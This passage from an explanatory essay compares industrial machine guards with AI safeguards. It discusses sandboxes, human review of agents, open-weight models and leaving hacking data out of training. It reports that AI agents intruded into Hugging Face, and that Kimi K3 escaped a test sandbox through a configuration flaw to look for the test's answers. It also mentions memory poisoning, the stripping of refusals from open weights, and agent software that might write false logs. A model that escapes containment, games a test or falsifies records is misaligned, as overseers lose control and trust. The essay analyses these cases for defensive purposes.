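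False alarms can drive honest people away from a safeguard. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to help analyze the attack, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. They broke no rule, but the filters no longer affected their work.

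A machine builder would solve this with a special mode for maintenance. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, pointed out that no leading AI provider offered incident responders a comparable, verified way to get past the filters. The lesson carries over to AI, but a provider has to do more to confirm who is asking, because anyone can type that they are investigating an attack, while a machine's maintenance mode works only for someone standing next to it.

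### Harm to other people

A factory worker who bypasses a machine guard usually risks his own hand. In the earlier example, the worker expected to lose 15 hours a year by bypassing the guard, 10 of them from the risk of injury. If that risk fell entirely on strangers, a selfish worker would count only the other 5 hours and would be willing to bypass the guard for a much smaller time saving.

Car crashes can hurt other people more than the driver being monitored. In 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera, hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia. Two other drivers died and the Ford's driver had minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents. A second BlueCruise crash, in San Antonio, killed one person. CBT News reports that investigators found that neither Ford driver had tried to brake and that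 the monitoring system did not deal effectively with distraction.

With a coding agent, the user may face no physical risk. The customers who lose their records or can't pick up a rental car never saw the approval prompt. Warnings about danger should therefore have less effect on AI users than on machine operators, and employers will have to depend more on blocks and on making the safe way easy. Making the safe way easier works no matter who would be hurt, because it reduces what the user gains from a bypass.

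The contrast with hospitals is weaker. A nurse who skips a scan endangers the patient, so hospital safeguards already have to work without the user's fear of injury. That fear isn't very reliable anyway, since the people apparently asleep in moving Teslas were risking their own lives.

### Models that change within months

An assessment of a milling machine will probably remain useful for years, but AI models change much faster. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026 and solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company that had judged its sandbox strong enough for Kimi K3 would have had to test it again about three months later.

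Users' habits may also become outdated when the model changes. A developer who has learned over six months which of an agent's commands need a close look may apply the same habits to a new model that makes different mistakes. Companies should therefore repeat their seeded tests whenever they change models, and track override rates separately before and after each change. Otherwise, they might blame staff for a rise in overrides that the new model caused.

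Some systems can also change between updates. Many agents store notes from one session and use them in later ones. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that false or malicious content in this memory can influence an agent long after the original conversation. They recommend testing safeguards over long series of interactions, because a system that is safe in a single exchange may not stay safe.

Fast change also makes bad safeguards easier to fix. Tesla could send new software to almost every recalled car, and an AI provider that runs its own model can correct a safeguard for all its users in a day. But the cars in the reminder study ran twelve versions of Tesla's software during data collection, which makes it harder to tell which changes in behavior came from learning and which came from updates.

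### Agents that outrun their reviewers

During the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents took more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed 47 hours without a break to read them all. Adding a second reviewer to every action would only double the work.

A two-person rule is still practical for a few serious actions. Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting an agent take low-risk actions automatically, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring an independent check for high-risk ones. But an agent can combine thousands of low-risk actions into something dangerous. Operators therefore also need containment, to limit how far a failure can spread, and automatic stops that don't wait for anyone to notice. The carriers' rule that anyone may halt the work remains useful, but an agent may finish doing something wrong before a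 person sees it.

An agent may also find a gap in a safeguard by itself. In 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test in Britain by using a configuration flaw to reach the internet, according to the OECD incident database entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that it was looking for the test's answers. According to the OECD entry, no direct harm occurred.

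An agent can exploit a flaw in its sandbox without wanting freedom or wishing anyone harm. This agent's task was to score well, and using the flaw was a quick way to do that. The flaw was apparently a mistake by the people who set up the sandbox, not a deliberate bypass. A factory machine, by contrast, won't search for a gap in its guard, so the gap is dangerous only if a worker reaches through it.

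An agent's equivalents of the tape and untracked keys in ISO's standard are the passwords, tools and network connections it can reach, including any a developer left accessible for convenience. A spare credential is more dangerous than a spare actuator because an agent may find and use a credential that no employee remembers.

### When users hold the safeguards

A Tesla owner can fool the driver-monitoring system but can't easily rewrite it. Openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, is easier to change. It runs on a device that people add to their own cars, and its code is public, so anyone with the skill can edit the part that watches the driver. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency opened its investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed 3 people and injured 11. The number of crashes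 doesn't indicate whether any of the drivers had altered the monitoring.

Open-weight models give users similar control. When a provider runs a model on its own servers, it can put a classifier in front of the model, keep a log and suspend a user's account. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, they are both user and operator, and none of those safeguards apply unless they install them. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and they can remove much of that by training the model further or altering the weights directly. The developer can't undo the change or recall the copies.

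Some AI models have few effective safeguards to remove. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits when British and American government institutes tested it. According to SecureWorld, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers described them as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one person or program can download a model many times. ThreatDown also sells security products, so it may benefit from high counts.

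Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. It warns that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model delays access to its abilities by months, which gives defenders some time to fix vulnerable software.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

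A developer can try to make a safeguard last by never teaching the model the dangerous skill. A user who removes the model's refusals then gains less, because the model has less of the skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. Before releasing the weights, it removed both from the training but kept ordinary programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

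Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each model got a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The released model succeeded on 81 percent of tasks and the other version on 90.5 percent. Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

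The effect was probably small because hacking overlaps heavily with programming. Finding and fixing a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. Leaving out material might work better for dangerous knowledge that has little to do with ordinary tasks, although the hacking results can't establish that.

The scores also don't show how long the effect lasts. They measure the model as Moonshot trained it, before any user had tried to restore what was missing. A determined user could train it on security material or supply the material along with a request. Either takes more effort than removing a refusal, but a user has to retrain the model only once and can then share it.

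Moonshot says it doesn't want its open models to push hacking ability beyond what is already available, which is a more modest aim than making them harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, an open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7 percent. This supports Moonshot's claim, but it also means that anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model.

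Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, and Hugging Face's investigators did need one. A company can use an open-weight model without giving every employee the weights. It can run the model on a server that only administrators control, with a classifier, a log and limited credentials. Those safeguards restrict its staff much as they would with a closed model, but they don't restrict outsiders who have downloaded the same weights.

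The table applies these differences to the lessons from factories, hospitals and other hazardous work.

| Lesson | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action instead of posting a warning | Carries over | A sandbox or limited credential doesn't depend on the model's judgment, if someone other than the user controls it |
| Leave no spare keys or actuators around | Carries over | An agent may find and use any credential within its reach |
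| Remove the reason to bypass | Carries over | It reduces the user's gain even when the harm would fall on others |
| Provide a special mode for legitimate work | Carries over with changes | A filter can't tell a defender from an attacker, so the provider has to verify who is asking |
| Require two people | Carries over with changes | Agents act too fast for people to review everything, so the rule suits only rare, serious actions |
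| Keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Carries over with changes | The software that runs the agent may write a false log, so a separate system has to keep its own |
| Track override rates | Carries over with changes | Users adapt to warnings, and each new model can change the rate |
| Let anyone stop the work | Carries over with changes | Damage can be complete before a person reacts, so some stops have to be automatic |
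| Expect fear of injury to discourage bypasses | Fails in most cases | The harm often falls on people other than the user |
| Assess a safeguard once and rely on the result for years | Fails | Models and their abilities change within months |
| Build the safeguard into the product | Fails for downloaded open-weight models | Whoever holds the weights can alter it, and the developer can't recall the copies |
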